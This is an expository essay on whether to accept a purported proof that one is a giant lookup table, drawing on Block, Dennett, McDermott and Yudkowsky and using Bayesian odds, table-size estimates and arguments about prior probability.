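# Should You Believe a Proof That You Are a Lookup Table? Weighing a Purported Proof Against a Strong Prior Belief

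## The question, and what a reader needs to follow it

A giant lookup table, or GLUT, is a device that produces each response by looking up the stored entry for all the input it has received so far, with no other processing. Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have used imaginary GLUTs to ask whether something could behave exactly like a thinking person without thinking. A different question belongs to epistemology, the study of what people have good reason to believe. If you were shown apparently conclusive evidence that such a table produces everything you say and do, should you accept the conclusion, or should you infer that the evidence contains a mistake or that someone is deceiving you?

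Suppose you have had a scan for a minor complaint, and a research team at the hospital asks you back. The images show a dense storage device where you expected brain tissue. The team lets you browse a duplicate of the device, in which each entry pairs a long record of sights and sounds with a set of muscle movements. Then someone gives you a sealed printout and invites you to say anything you like. You say that this is absurd and that you have left the oven on. You open the printout and find the same words. The team concludes that you are a lookup table and that nothing in your head has ever worked anything out.

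The scans, the device and the printout together make up a purported proof, which is a text, demonstration or inspection that someone offers as conclusive but whose correctness is still in question. Calling a proof "purported" does not imply that it is wrong, since some purported proofs are sound.

### A table and a procedure

Small lookup tables are common in programming. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, gives the example of a program that needs the product of two whole numbers from 1 to 100. The programmer can write a procedure that computes each product on request, or can compute all 10,000 products beforehand and store them in a table. To find 37 times 48, the procedure multiplies 37 by 40 to get 1,480, multiplies 37 by 8 to get 296, and adds the results. The table program looks up row 37, column 48. Both return 1,776, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell which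 program produced them.

The table and the procedure work very differently inside. If a clerk mistyped one cell, the table would give one wrong product and 9,999 right ones, while a mistake in the procedure's rule for carrying would cause wrong answers throughout the range. The table also has no entry for 101 times 3, which the procedure can work out like any other product.

A table that holds a conversation must be indexed by the whole conversation so far, because a sensible reply depends on more than the last remark. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives an example in which a judge remarks on the sunshine, the machine replies that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to having lied. The machine then looks up that whole sequence and finds a joke about having passed the first part of the test.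 The same admission at the end of another conversation would lead to a different entry. So you cannot expose a well-made table by asking it the same question twice, because the conversation is longer the second time and the builders could have stored an irritated reply for it. McDermott also has the table store a time in milliseconds for each character, so that a long division takes longer than an addition.

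### Block's machine

The human-sized version comes from an argument about what intelligence is. McDermott finds a casual mention of the idea by John McCarthy in 1956, but credits Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with the first thorough analysis. Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. He argued against a refined version of the idea behind the test, that intelligence is just the capacity to give a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli, whatever goes on inside.

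To refute this, Block described a machine that has the capacity but, he thought, no intelligence. English has finitely many words, so a typist could produce only a finite, though enormous, number of strings of sentences in an hour. A large team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party talks sense throughout, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the hour. The machine always talks sense, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in the transcript is the programmers'.

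Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, a doctrine he called psychologism. He would still count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology worked on quite different principles from ours. His machine lacks a certain richness of processing between question and answer, though he admitted that he could not say much about what that richness consists in. He also extended the argument beyond typed conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures, and there are only finitely many such series of a given length, so a team could in principle catalogue responses to all of them and put the catalogue in a robot. The device in the hospital is a table of this kind.

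McDermott rejects Block's argument, though he reports that almost everyone who hears it agrees with it. An automatic transformation could turn a computer model of a mind into a table, and he argues that anyone who grants mental states to the model should grant the same ones to the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

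Block needed only a logically possible machine. He was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, even if no one could ever build it. The hospital team makes a much stronger claim, that such a table exists and is in your head. You can accept Block's argument and still find the team's claim extremely improbable.

### Believing it, or suspecting a trick

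One natural response to the story is to accept the discovery and revise one's opinion of the person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that if he discovered that such a table controlled you, he would conclude that you were not a person but an elaborate phony. In the same passage, he denied that this was a serious possibility, because the table would have to be larger than the visible universe and the machine would have to consult it at trillions of times the speed of light. He thought the only realistic way for a machine to keep up an unrestricted conversation in real time was to work out its responses on the spot from the meaning of what it received.

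Dennett views the table more favorably in *Get Real* (1994), a long reply to his critics, where he compares it to the book of figures in which navigators look up their position. The navigator is not mindless, and it was sensible for someone to do the trigonometry in advance. Dennett thought that if a contestant in a Turing test turned out to be looking up its replies, an intelligent agent might still be at work, though we might inspect the machine and remain unsure who the agent was. The two remarks are consistent if the agent is whoever compiled the table, since the wit would then be the compiler's and the speaker in front of you would still be a phony.

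The opposite response is to suspect a trick. If a table of the required size could not fit into a skull, or anywhere else, then the scans show something other than a table. There is also a precedent for doubting displays of machinery. Block mentions an infamous "machine" of long ago in which a very small person hid, listened to the questions and produced the answers.

Anyone who agrees with Dennett that the table is not a serious possibility has grounds to doubt an apparent discovery of one. A sentence that begins "if I discovered" leaves out the possibility of error, because one can only discover what is true. Dennett also acknowledged that accepting such a discovery would mean giving up his whole theory of mind. He wrote in *Get Real* that if he ever met a plausible believer that lacked the inner structure he thinks belief requires, what to call it would be the least of his worries, because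 that theory would be refuted.

### When the table is you

Most writers on the subject treat the lookup table as something you talk to. Hal Finney (1997) described the "humongous lookup table" this way in *PHIL/AI*, a post to the Extropians mailing list. He compared it to a telephone, a channel into the past through which you talk to the mind whose responses went into the table. Yudkowsky later made the same comparison with a cellphone. Neither comparison helps you decide what to think if you turn out to be the table yourself.

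Block put the question in the first person in two of the objections he answered. In one, he considers what he would say if human beings, himself included, processed information just as his machine does. He replied that he was not very sure. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do inside, in which case he would have to call his machine intelligent. But conceding this would trouble him no more than it troubles an atheist to concede that if he were God, God would exist. This reasoning would let the whole species count as intelligent, but it wouldn't help you if you alone ran on a table, because the word would still get its meaning from everyone else.

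The other objection is to Block's certainty that we are not like the machine. Block thought that no one could raise it without being somewhat facetious. Readers can easily come up with responses to his arguments, and he found it absurd to suppose that someone long ago recorded both the arguments and the responses and put them in the readers' brains. He added that the evidence from experimental psychology, though crude, is overwhelmingly against the idea. Block thus considered what to say if he were convinced that we are lookup tables, and what to say when there is no evidence that we are. He did not consider the case where you have scans offered as evidence and have yet to decide how strong that evidence is.

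That decision is harder when the scans are of you. You could check scans of your neighbour with your own reasoning, which nobody has questioned and which no conclusion about him would undermine. But with your own scans, the team is also disputing your ability to check them. On their account, you never followed the argument, and your agreement with its last step was also looked up in the table.

Unlike an observer, you also have an apparent acquaintance with your own thinking. When you multiply 37 by 48 in your head, you seem to pass through 1,480 and 296. This experience is not enough on its own to reject the proof, because a body controlled by a table would report the same intermediate steps, and the team could show you the entries where it does so.

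### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that you give to a claim before you consider the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability that you give to it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the force of the evidence: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent makes odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

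posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the usual version. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a smoke alarm wakes you at night. On any night the odds of a fire in your home are, say, 1 to 10,000. The alarm sounds on 95 per cent of nights with a fire and, because of burnt toast or a failing battery, on 0.2 per cent of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.002, or 475. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 475 to 10,000, or about 1 to 21, which is a probability of between 4 and 5 per cent. You should get out of bed, because ignoring a real fire could be disastrous, but you should not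 yet believe that the house is burning.

Then you smell smoke. Suppose that people smell it in 80 per cent of real fires that set off the alarm, and in 2 per cent of false alarms. The ratio is 40, which raises the odds of a fire to 19,000 to 10,000, or nearly two to one.

False alarms affect the first ratio far more than missed fires do. A detector that never missed a fire would raise the ratio only from 475 to 500, while halving the rate of false alarms would double it. So you can't judge how strong a piece of evidence is without knowing how often it turns up when the claim is false.

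Yudkowsky states much the same idea as a rule of thumb: every improbable-seeming belief needs an equivalent amount of evidence to justify it. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 just to become as likely as not.

Block designed his lookup-table machine to talk as sensibly as a person, so your fluent conversation in the hospital is as probable if you are such a table as if you are not. Its likelihood ratio is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no evidence against the team's conclusion. The same is true of psychological experiments that record only what people answer and how quickly, since a table can store the timings too. Block's confidence that we are not tables therefore has to rest mostly on the prior, which reflects how unlikely it is that anyone compiled such a table and installed it. The scans and the printout could have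 a ratio well above 1. How far above depends on how often people who are not tables would be shown scans and printouts like these.

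## Find out what the proof claims: three meanings of "you are a lookup table"

You need to know what the team's conclusion means before you can assign it a prior. "You are a lookup table" could mean only that a long enough table could list what you would do in any situation. That is close to a truism, and very probably true of you and everyone on the team. It could also mean that a GLUT in your skull looks up each of your replies, using the full record of what you have seen and heard as the key. Or it could mean that your brain passes through much the same internal states as you always supposed, but looks up each state instead of working it out. Either of these last two would be an astonishing discovery.

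### A list of everything you would do

Take an agent that receives one of k distinguishable inputs at each step and lives for at most T steps. Suppose it is also deterministic, so that its present state and its latest input settle both its reply and its next state. Call the starting state s₀ and the inputs i₁, i₂ and so on. If g gives the next state and h gives the reply, then:

first reply = h(s₀, i₁)

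state after the first input: s₁ = g(s₀, i₁)

second reply = h(s₁, i₂) = h(g(s₀, i₁), i₂)

The starting state is always the same, so the second reply depends only on i₁ and i₂. The same substitution works at every later step, so each reply is a function of the inputs so far. The number of possible input histories is finite (k + k² + … + k^T), so one could in principle write a lookup table that lists every history with the reply that follows it.

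A lamp has one button that turns it on and off, and each second someone either presses the button or doesn't. A table with a row for every possible sequence of up to three seconds has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows, one of which reads "press, no press, press: off". The table perfectly describes the lamp's behavior over those three seconds, although the lamp contains a switch and no table.

McDermott shows how to turn an ordinary conversational program into a table mechanically. The program is a loop that reads a remark and reacts to it. You replace the reading step with a separate branch for every remark the judge could type. Within a branch the remark is fixed, so you can run the reaction in advance and keep only the text it produces and its timing. You then do the same for the next remark in every branch, until the hour-long conversation ends. If the program stored the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband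 is Herb, the table doesn't store that fact, but "Herb" appears in every reply that would have used it.

The argument still works if some events in the brain happen by chance. McDermott generates the random numbers beforehand and builds the results into the table, but the table could instead list a probability for each possible reply. An endless life would require an infinite table, but Finney (1999), in *Re: Implementation*, avoids this by limiting conversations to 100 years.

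So if someone proves that a table could list your behaviour, you should believe it, but you need not change anything else you believe about yourself, because the table doesn't settle how you arrive at your replies. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that a full table would contain enough information to reconstruct the program behind it. Finney doubted this, because the table does not record emotions or the answers a person considered and rejected, and some people keep secrets all their lives. If Finney is right, two people could think quite differently and still have the same table.

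### A GLUT in your skull

On the hospital team's account, the table is a physical thing that moves your muscles. Only the GLUT's record of inputs changes as you live. When you multiply 37 by 48, nothing in you has to represent the intermediate result 1,480 at any point, even if you say that number aloud.

Evidence that you are a GLUT has to show how you produce your replies, as well as which replies you give. A diagram of all your possible histories, branching at every input, would not be enough because, as McDermott points out, it also describes a computer that runs for a fixed time and never returns to an earlier state. Each point in the diagram is a state of the machine, and the machine might get from one state to the next by revising stored sentences or adjusting the weights of a neural network.

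### A table of next states

Lee Corbin, who debated lookup tables with Finney in 2001, described a different kind of table. Corbin (2008), in *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, illustrates it with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A computer normally works out each cell's next state from its immediate neighbours. Corbin's simple table instead uses the whole board as one long address, where the next board is stored. A similar table for a brain would take its complete present state and latest input and return its next state.

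Corbin worried that this was too close to real computation. An address that spells out the board cell by cell contains everything a simple program needs to compute the next board. So he added a perfect hash, a procedure that scrambles each state into a unique address. If s is the current state, f(s) its address and s′ the next state, the device stores s′ at f(s). To hold a conversation, it adds your latest syllable to its current state, hashes the result and fetches the next state, which might include the start of a reply.

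Corbin argued that such a device would not be conscious. *Re: Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?* (Corbin, 2001) had compared it with ordinary computation and with playback. In ordinary computation, each part of the board changes in response to the parts next to it, much as a pulse moves along a nerve fibre. In playback, a mechanical arm puts stored pictures on the board in a fixed order, and nothing on the board affects what comes next. Corbin expected to win the argument if hashed lookup turned out to be more like playback.

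But unlike playback, a table of next states responds to what you say to it. Finney made this point in a message that Corbin (2001) quotes in *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*. The address presumably carries as much information as your brain does, and each change of address depends on your experience. James Rogers, whom Corbin (2001) quotes in *Re: Emulation vs. Simulation*, objected that such a device is a finite-state machine, which has a context that a dictionary lacks.

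Whatever the answer about consciousness, a proof that you run on a table of next states would overturn less of what you believe than a proof that you are a GLUT. You could still pass through a state that holds 1,480 on the way to 1,776, and still remember a friend's name because it carries over from one state to the next. But you would be wrong about how each state leads to the next.

Stuart Armstrong had already answered Corbin with a small mathematical model in *Re: The GLUT and functionalism* (2008). The model's states are polynomials, and its table takes each one to a polynomial of the next lower degree, as differentiation does. For example, 3x² + 5x + 1 goes to 6x + 5, which goes to 6. Armstrong compares the table with the rule that the degree falls by one at each step, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The rule has low complexity,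 but an arbitrary table that obeys it has high complexity because the program has to list the table's pairs.

Hashing replaces every polynomial with a scrambled code, so the three above might become QX7, 2MV and B90. The degree still falls at each step, but to state the rule in terms of the codes, you have to say which codes stand for polynomials of which degree. That requires a description of the scrambling, which makes the simple rule very complex. Armstrong states as a theorem that hashing can raise the rule's complexity, relative to the table's, by as large a factor as you like. He gives no proof, and admits that he has not calculated it but thinks it obvious.

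As Corbin noticed, Armstrong's model scrambles the entries as well as the addresses, while Corbin's device stores ordinary states at scrambled addresses. If you watched the successive states of Corbin's device, you would still see the degree fall, but in Armstrong's model you would see only codes. So if the hospital team reports that it found no rule connecting the entries, this is weak evidence that there is none, because scrambling can hide a simple rule from anyone who lacks the key.

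### Between computing and looking up

People already use both lookup and computation. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues propose that you add two single digits by first deciding which is larger, which is computation, and then retrieving the sum from memory, which is lookup. On their account, 4 + 2 and 2 + 4 lead to the same stored fact because you compare the digits first.

Programs can also mix them. Suppose a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate set of entries for every name the judge might give. A program with one storage slot for the name can use the same entries for every name and fill in the right one when the judge asks. McDermott excludes such shortcuts from his table because anyone who adds enough of them is doing ordinary programming.

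In a later message, Finney (1999) described a gradual path from computation to a full table. Some programs for grids like the Game of Life keep a table of small regions. If a region is in the table, the program jumps several steps ahead. Otherwise, it computes the steps and may store the result. As the regions get larger, the program comes closer to looking up everything. If the original program is conscious and the full table is not, Finney asked, where along this path does consciousness disappear? Moravec, quoted by Mazer (2001) in *Re: 3 possible views of "consciousness"*, said nothing could justify drawing a line between partial tables and the full one.

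Program length can distinguish a lookup table from a procedure that computes its answers. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) observes that a procedure for adding 1 stays the same length however many numbers you try it on, while a table needs an entry for each. So if a program answers correctly on more inputs than it has room to store, it is not a pure table.

Harwood lets the table use the most efficient code possible. Suppose it holds m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times and has a code of lᵢ bits. For the codes to remain readable when they run together, the sum of 2^(−lᵢ) over all the distinct entries must be at most 1. The codes that make the table shortest under this constraint have lengths lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), so frequent entries get short codes. The table therefore needs at least this many bits:

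L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ)

If all the entries are different, this becomes m log₂ m. Harwood imagines a program of a million bits that seems to append a thousand zeros to any string. The formula reaches a million bits at about 63,000 entries, so roughly 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table.

You can apply this result only if you know the program's length, and it counts only the inputs that someone has tried. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds. Even if every second brought a new input and a new reply, the formula would give 5 billion entries of about 32 bits each, or 20 gigabytes. Your replies so far therefore cannot rule out a table larger than that. A GLUT would be enormous because of its entries for everything that might have happened to you but didn't.

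A commenter on Harwood's post called his distinction somewhat arbitrary, because programs lie on a spectrum. One program might find an answer only by trying every candidate and checking whether it is right. Another might divide the input by N and look up the remainder. It isn't clear whether to call these tables. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist. He counts something as a lookup table if you can point to a separate row for each input and its output, which you can't do when many inputs share a remainder. A second commenter, worried about hashed inputs, said that to rule out a table anywhere in a program you have to consider the number of distinct outputs, and Harwood agreed.

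The first commenter is right that no exact point separates computing from looking up. But the team claims the extreme case, in which every reply has its own entry and no other processing takes place. Evidence that you retrieve some sums from memory does little to support that claim.

### Which claim does the evidence support?

We can test the argument on someone who plainly works things out, such as a pupil doing long division on paper. If it applies equally well to the pupil, it shows at most that a table could list your behaviour. The sealed printout shows no more than this, since anyone who knew the pupil's method could write down the answer beforehand.

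If the argument does depend on what is inside you, it matters what changes between one input and the next. In a GLUT, only the record of inputs changes. If the device also has a state that its own activity alters, it is not a GLUT, and the next question is whether it computes its next state or looks it up.

An experiment could help distinguish a GLUT from a table of next states. In McDermott's conversation about the sunshine, suppose someone replaces the machine's remark about the forecast with one about trams, and the judge still types the same confession. A GLUT would still make the same joke, because its entries depend only on what the judge has typed. In a table of next states, an altered state could affect every later state and, through them, the later replies.

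### From a list to a mechanism

Here is an argument that proves the modest claim and announces the astonishing one:

1. You can tell apart only finitely many inputs, and your life has finitely many moments.
2. The state of your brain and your latest input determine what you do next.
3. So there is a table that lists what you would do after every possible history.
4. So your behaviour comes from a lookup table.

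The first three steps are sound if the premises are true. McDermott quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who argue in much the same way that someone could in principle write such a table for any of us. They stop before step 4, which doesn't follow. The same reasoning would show that the lamp contains a list of 14 rows, or that a program that multiplies 37 by 48 digit by digit has stored all 10,000 products. In step 3, "there is a table" means that a list exists in the mathematical sense, but step 4 requires a table in your skull that moves your tongue. McDermott's conversion of a program into a table doesn't justify step 4 either, because it shows what someone could do with unlimited space and time and gives you no reason to think that anyone has done it to you.

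Philosophers have pointed out similar slides from one claim to another in arguments about computers and minds. Searle (2002) thinks it trivially true that a computer could, under some description, simulate the brain's operations. He treats whether running a program is enough for understanding as a separate question, and answers no. Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* discusses a mistake that Jack Copeland named the "Church–Turing fallacy". The argument starts from the premise that the mind is a mechanism, adds the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure), and concludes without further evidence that the mind works by computing.

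Someone who finds the idea of being a GLUT absurd may make the opposite mistake of rejecting a proof that stops at step 3, and waste time looking for an error that isn't there.

The hospital team has evidence about the inside of your skull, so you can't dismiss its case as merely inferring step 4 from step 3. But the duplicate you browsed shows only that someone has written down many histories and replies. The team still has to show that the device in your head holds the same entries, and that your muscles move because of them.

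## Estimate how probable the claim was before the proof

The prior for the hospital team's claim depends only on what you knew before the first scan, which was what most people know about brains, storage devices and human reproduction. A giant lookup table (GLUT) would be far too large to fit in a head, and it is hard to see who could have filled it. But either objection could contain a mistake, so the prior is not quite zero.

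### How large the table would be

Even a short conversation in a small vocabulary needs an impossibly large table. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky supposes that two speakers exchange twenty remarks of ten words each and keep to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. Each of the 200 words can be any of the 850, so the number of possible conversations is:

850^200 ≈ 7.6 × 10^585

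The table doesn't need an entry for every one of these. Its own remarks follow from what the other speaker has said so far, so McDermott leaves them out of the index. That leaves ten remarks, or 100 words:

850^100 ≈ 8.7 × 10^292

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole entry, the table would need about 10^213 such universes.

The number of entries is so large because each further remark multiplies it by 850^10, or about 2 × 10^29. A human brain has roughly 10^26 atoms, so at one atom per entry it couldn't hold the replies to an opening remark. By the third remark, the entries outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

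Nearly all of these strings of words are gibberish, but the number is still enormous without them. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of these make sense, a figure Block admits is arbitrary, and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. Counting only the interrogator's fifty sentences reduces this to 10^750.

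McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates that this allows 3.3 × 10^367 different inputs at a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is some 10^20 times smaller than a proton. A lookup table for fifty turns would need about 10^18,350 entries. McDermott gives 10^17,500, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the difference doesn't affect his conclusion.

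A lookup table in your brain would need an entry for every possible history of sights and sounds over a lifetime. Even if you could tell apart only two inputs each second, such as light and dark, the number of possible histories would double every second. At one atom per entry, the table would outgrow your brain in under a minute and a half and the observable universe in under four and a half minutes.

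If the builders compressed the table to fit in a head, the result wouldn't be a GLUT, because a device that small could produce your replies only by exploiting patterns among them. McDermott points out that a device needs only a few kilobytes to record which of his 10^17,500 positions a conversation has reached. But it also needs circuitry to get from each position to the next, and if the entries follow no pattern, the expected number of components grows exponentially with the number of bits in that record.

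*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) concludes that the mind cannot be a lookup table, because human minds can pass the Turing test and a table that could do so would need more space than the observable universe contains.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether any program that passes a Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. If so, the giant table is about the best anyone can do. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this, and it wouldn't help the hospital team even if it were true. Your brain holds conversations and weighs about three pounds, so you would have to conclude that brains do something no efficient program can do, which doesn't imply that they contain tables.

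### Who filled it

Even a small table is very unlikely to be right unless someone works out its entries. If you fill each of the 10,000 cells of a multiplication table with a random whole number from 1 to 10,000, the chance that every product is correct is 1 in 10^40,000. Anyone who finds a correct table can safely assume that a person or a machine did the multiplication.

Yudkowsky asks the same question about a GLUT. Philosophers can usually stipulate whatever they like in a thought experiment, but he argues that the origin matters here, because a table that matches a human brain is enormously improbable and something has to account for it. He considers three possible origins:

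- Someone computed the entries from a complete specification of the brain. Finney had a similar idea, in which the builders run every possible conversation through a conscious program and record its replies.
- The entries came from a random source.
- Someone picked the right table out of a bin containing every possible table, in which case whatever recognised the right one did the real work.

Yudkowsky used his list to look for the mind behind the table's remarks about consciousness, but you can also use it to estimate how likely it is that anyone made a table for you.

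Computing the entries would require a working model of you before you were born, because the table has to produce your first cry. The builders would then have to run the model through every life you might have had. But anyone with a model small enough to run could have put it in your head instead of the table. Picking the right table from the bin would be no easier, since there are far more possible tables than there are entries in any one of them.

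To account for your life so far, a random table would need sensible replies only in the entries you have used. If you are forty, and each second of your life used one entry with an even chance of being sensible, the chance that all of them were sensible is about 1 in 10^380,000,000. Even if they all were, you would have no reason to expect the next entry to be sensible, so you would have to expect to start talking nonsense within a few seconds.

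Ordinary biology couldn't have filled the table either. You grew from a single cell whose DNA holds less than two gigabytes of information, far too little to specify 10^292 unrelated entries. You couldn't have learned them from experience, because nearly all of them concern things that never happened to you.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the origin of life to drawing a working table by luck, with evolution explaining the rest of the improbability. But natural selection can favour an entry only if some ancestor used it, and your ancestors met only a tiny fraction of the situations in the table. Selection can favour a general rule that handles new situations, but a brain that follows general rules isn't a giant lookup table.

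Besides excluding programming shortcuts, McDermott sets two more ground rules for these tables. Sentient beings must not have filled the table by acting out all the conversations, and we must allow that a computer model might explain human mental life, except for what experience feels like.

McDermott defends the ban on actors with a series of cases. In the first, an actor types Aunt Bertha's replies, which anyone would call cheating. Then a crowd of actors prepares a reply to every possible next remark, and the machine plays back the one that fits. Larger crowds work two remarks ahead, then three, until all the replies are recorded before the conversation starts. The delay grows with each case, but he doesn't think any delay is long enough to stop it from being cheating. A table filled by actors therefore only passes on their thoughts, like Finney's telephone. He prefers his automatic conversion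 of a model into a table, though he admits that it would take eons.

McDermott needs these rules because he is asking whether a table could have mental states. The hospital team can ignore the ban on actors, since a table filled in by actors would still be a table. But the team still has to explain where the table came from, and every explanation anyone has suggested is extremely implausible. McDermott says that if a robot controlled by such a table passed the Turing test, probably no one would believe that a table controlled it. He treats this as irrelevant to whether the table is conceivable, but it matters a great deal to anyone looking at the scans.

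### Why the prior is not zero

It is tempting to call the claim impossible. But the size and origin arguments might contain a mistake, and this possibility matters a great deal when the probabilities are so small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take it into account. They were writing about disasters such as the destruction of the Earth by a particle collider, which safety reports had judged extremely unlikely. They point out that such a report gives only the probability of a disaster if its own argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

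P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it is. The second term is then 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million. The overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

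Now let X be the claim that you are a GLUT, and A the statement that the argument against tables is sound. Suppose the argument fails with probability 10^-4, and that if it fails, the claim has a probability of 10^-8. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × 0.9999 + 10^-8 × 10^-4 ≈ 10^-12

This is about one in a trillion, even if the argument's own figure P(X | A) is 10^-100 or exactly zero. Calculating a still larger table doesn't lower the prior any further. To lower it, you would have to make the argument less likely to be wrong, or find reasons to doubt the claim even if the argument is wrong.

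These numbers are only illustrative, but some evidence exists on how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of the medical database MEDLINE, which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws must be more common than this, since many never lead to a retraction, so 10^-4 is optimistic for an average argument. The argument against tables is shorter than most and has a far wider margin for error, so the lower figure may be right for it.

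Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of calculation, modelling and theory. McDermott's slip shows that a calculation error is hardly a worry here. A modelling error is more plausible. The size argument depends on the entries being inside your head, but the device there could be a receiver for a table somewhere else. A receiver wouldn't help the team's claim much if the table still had to fit in the observable universe, and strictly it would make the claim false.

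The most worrying possibility is an error in the physics. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. He couldn't have allowed for heat from radioactive decay, which no one knew about. We might be just as ignorant about how much information can fit into a small space. Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, possibly ours, in which case his machine's tapes could fit into a volume the size of a human head.

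The size argument would also fail if our world were a computer simulation, because the storage limits we measure would then be features of the simulation, and whoever runs it might have far more room. If you think a simulation is fairly likely, your probability that the size argument fails should rise well above 10^-4. But your probability that you are a table if it fails should fall, because anyone able to simulate a person would have little reason to work out and store every life that person might have lived instead of just running the simulation.

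A mistake in the argument would remove an obstacle to the claim without providing evidence for it. If physicists announced that matter is infinitely divisible, that wouldn't give you a reason to suspect that your neighbours are lookup tables. P(X | not A) can therefore be as low as 10^-8, although Ord and colleagues admit that this is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

They also recommend combining independent arguments, because one may hold even if another fails. Infinitely divisible matter would defeat the size argument but wouldn't explain who filled the table. A simulation could defeat both arguments at once, since its owners would have the space for a table and might have the means to fill it. So you can't get the chance that both arguments fail by multiplying their separate chances of failure.

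Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own paper, whose method could also be wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that you should take an argument's figure at face value, the remaining 10 per cent would keep the prior at about 10^-13, down from 10^-12 but still enormously higher than the size argument alone would suggest.

It matters that the prior is small but not zero. If your prior odds were zero, multiplying them by any likelihood ratio would still give zero, and nothing the team showed you could change your mind. With prior odds of 10^-12, very strong evidence could still persuade you.

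### What your own experience adds

An outside observer could make all of these estimates, but you also know that you are having experiences. You would say so even if you were a lookup table, but you don't have to infer your own experience from what you say.

How much this evidence counts depends on whether a GLUT could have experiences too. Let q be the probability that it would have experiences like yours. If you aren't a table, you can expect to have such experiences, so the likelihood ratio is approximately:

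P(experience | table) / P(experience | not table) ≈ q / 1 = q

You multiply the prior odds by q to account for your experience. If you were certain that tables have no experience, q would be zero and you could reject the claim at once. If you were certain that they have experiences like yours, q would be 1 and your experience would not change the odds.

Yudkowsky thinks that a table pulled from the bin by chance would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. A commenter on his post offers a supporting argument about a tiny table that covers only the few sentences someone will actually say. As long as the conversation keeps to those sentences, the tiny table works exactly like the giant one. So if the giant table is conscious, either the tiny one is too, or the giant one's consciousness depends on entries the machine never reads. Both seem hard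 to believe.

Aaronson finds another reason to think that lookup tables have no experience in replies to Searle. To explain how a compact program could hold a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, but we can explain how a giant table works without supposing any of this. On this view, two devices with the same behaviour could differ in whether they are conscious because one is exponentially larger. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

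In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that scientists could test a theory of consciousness by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's inner workings with the experience they infer from what the system says and does. If they replace the system with a lookup table that behaves identically, their inference stays the same. If the theory's prediction depends on the inner workings, it changes and no longer matches the inference, so Hoel counts the theory as falsified. If the prediction depends only on behaviour, it always matches the inference, so no experiment could refute the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

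He concludes that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could judge such a table conscious. He extends this conclusion to today's large language models, which he considers much closer to lookup tables than human brains are. He argues that a theory based on continual learning could be both falsifiable and non-trivial for humans.

Hoel's argument gives you some reason to lower q, but not a conclusive one. Even if a theory of consciousness should be testable, as Hoel thinks, a table might have experiences that no testable theory could establish.

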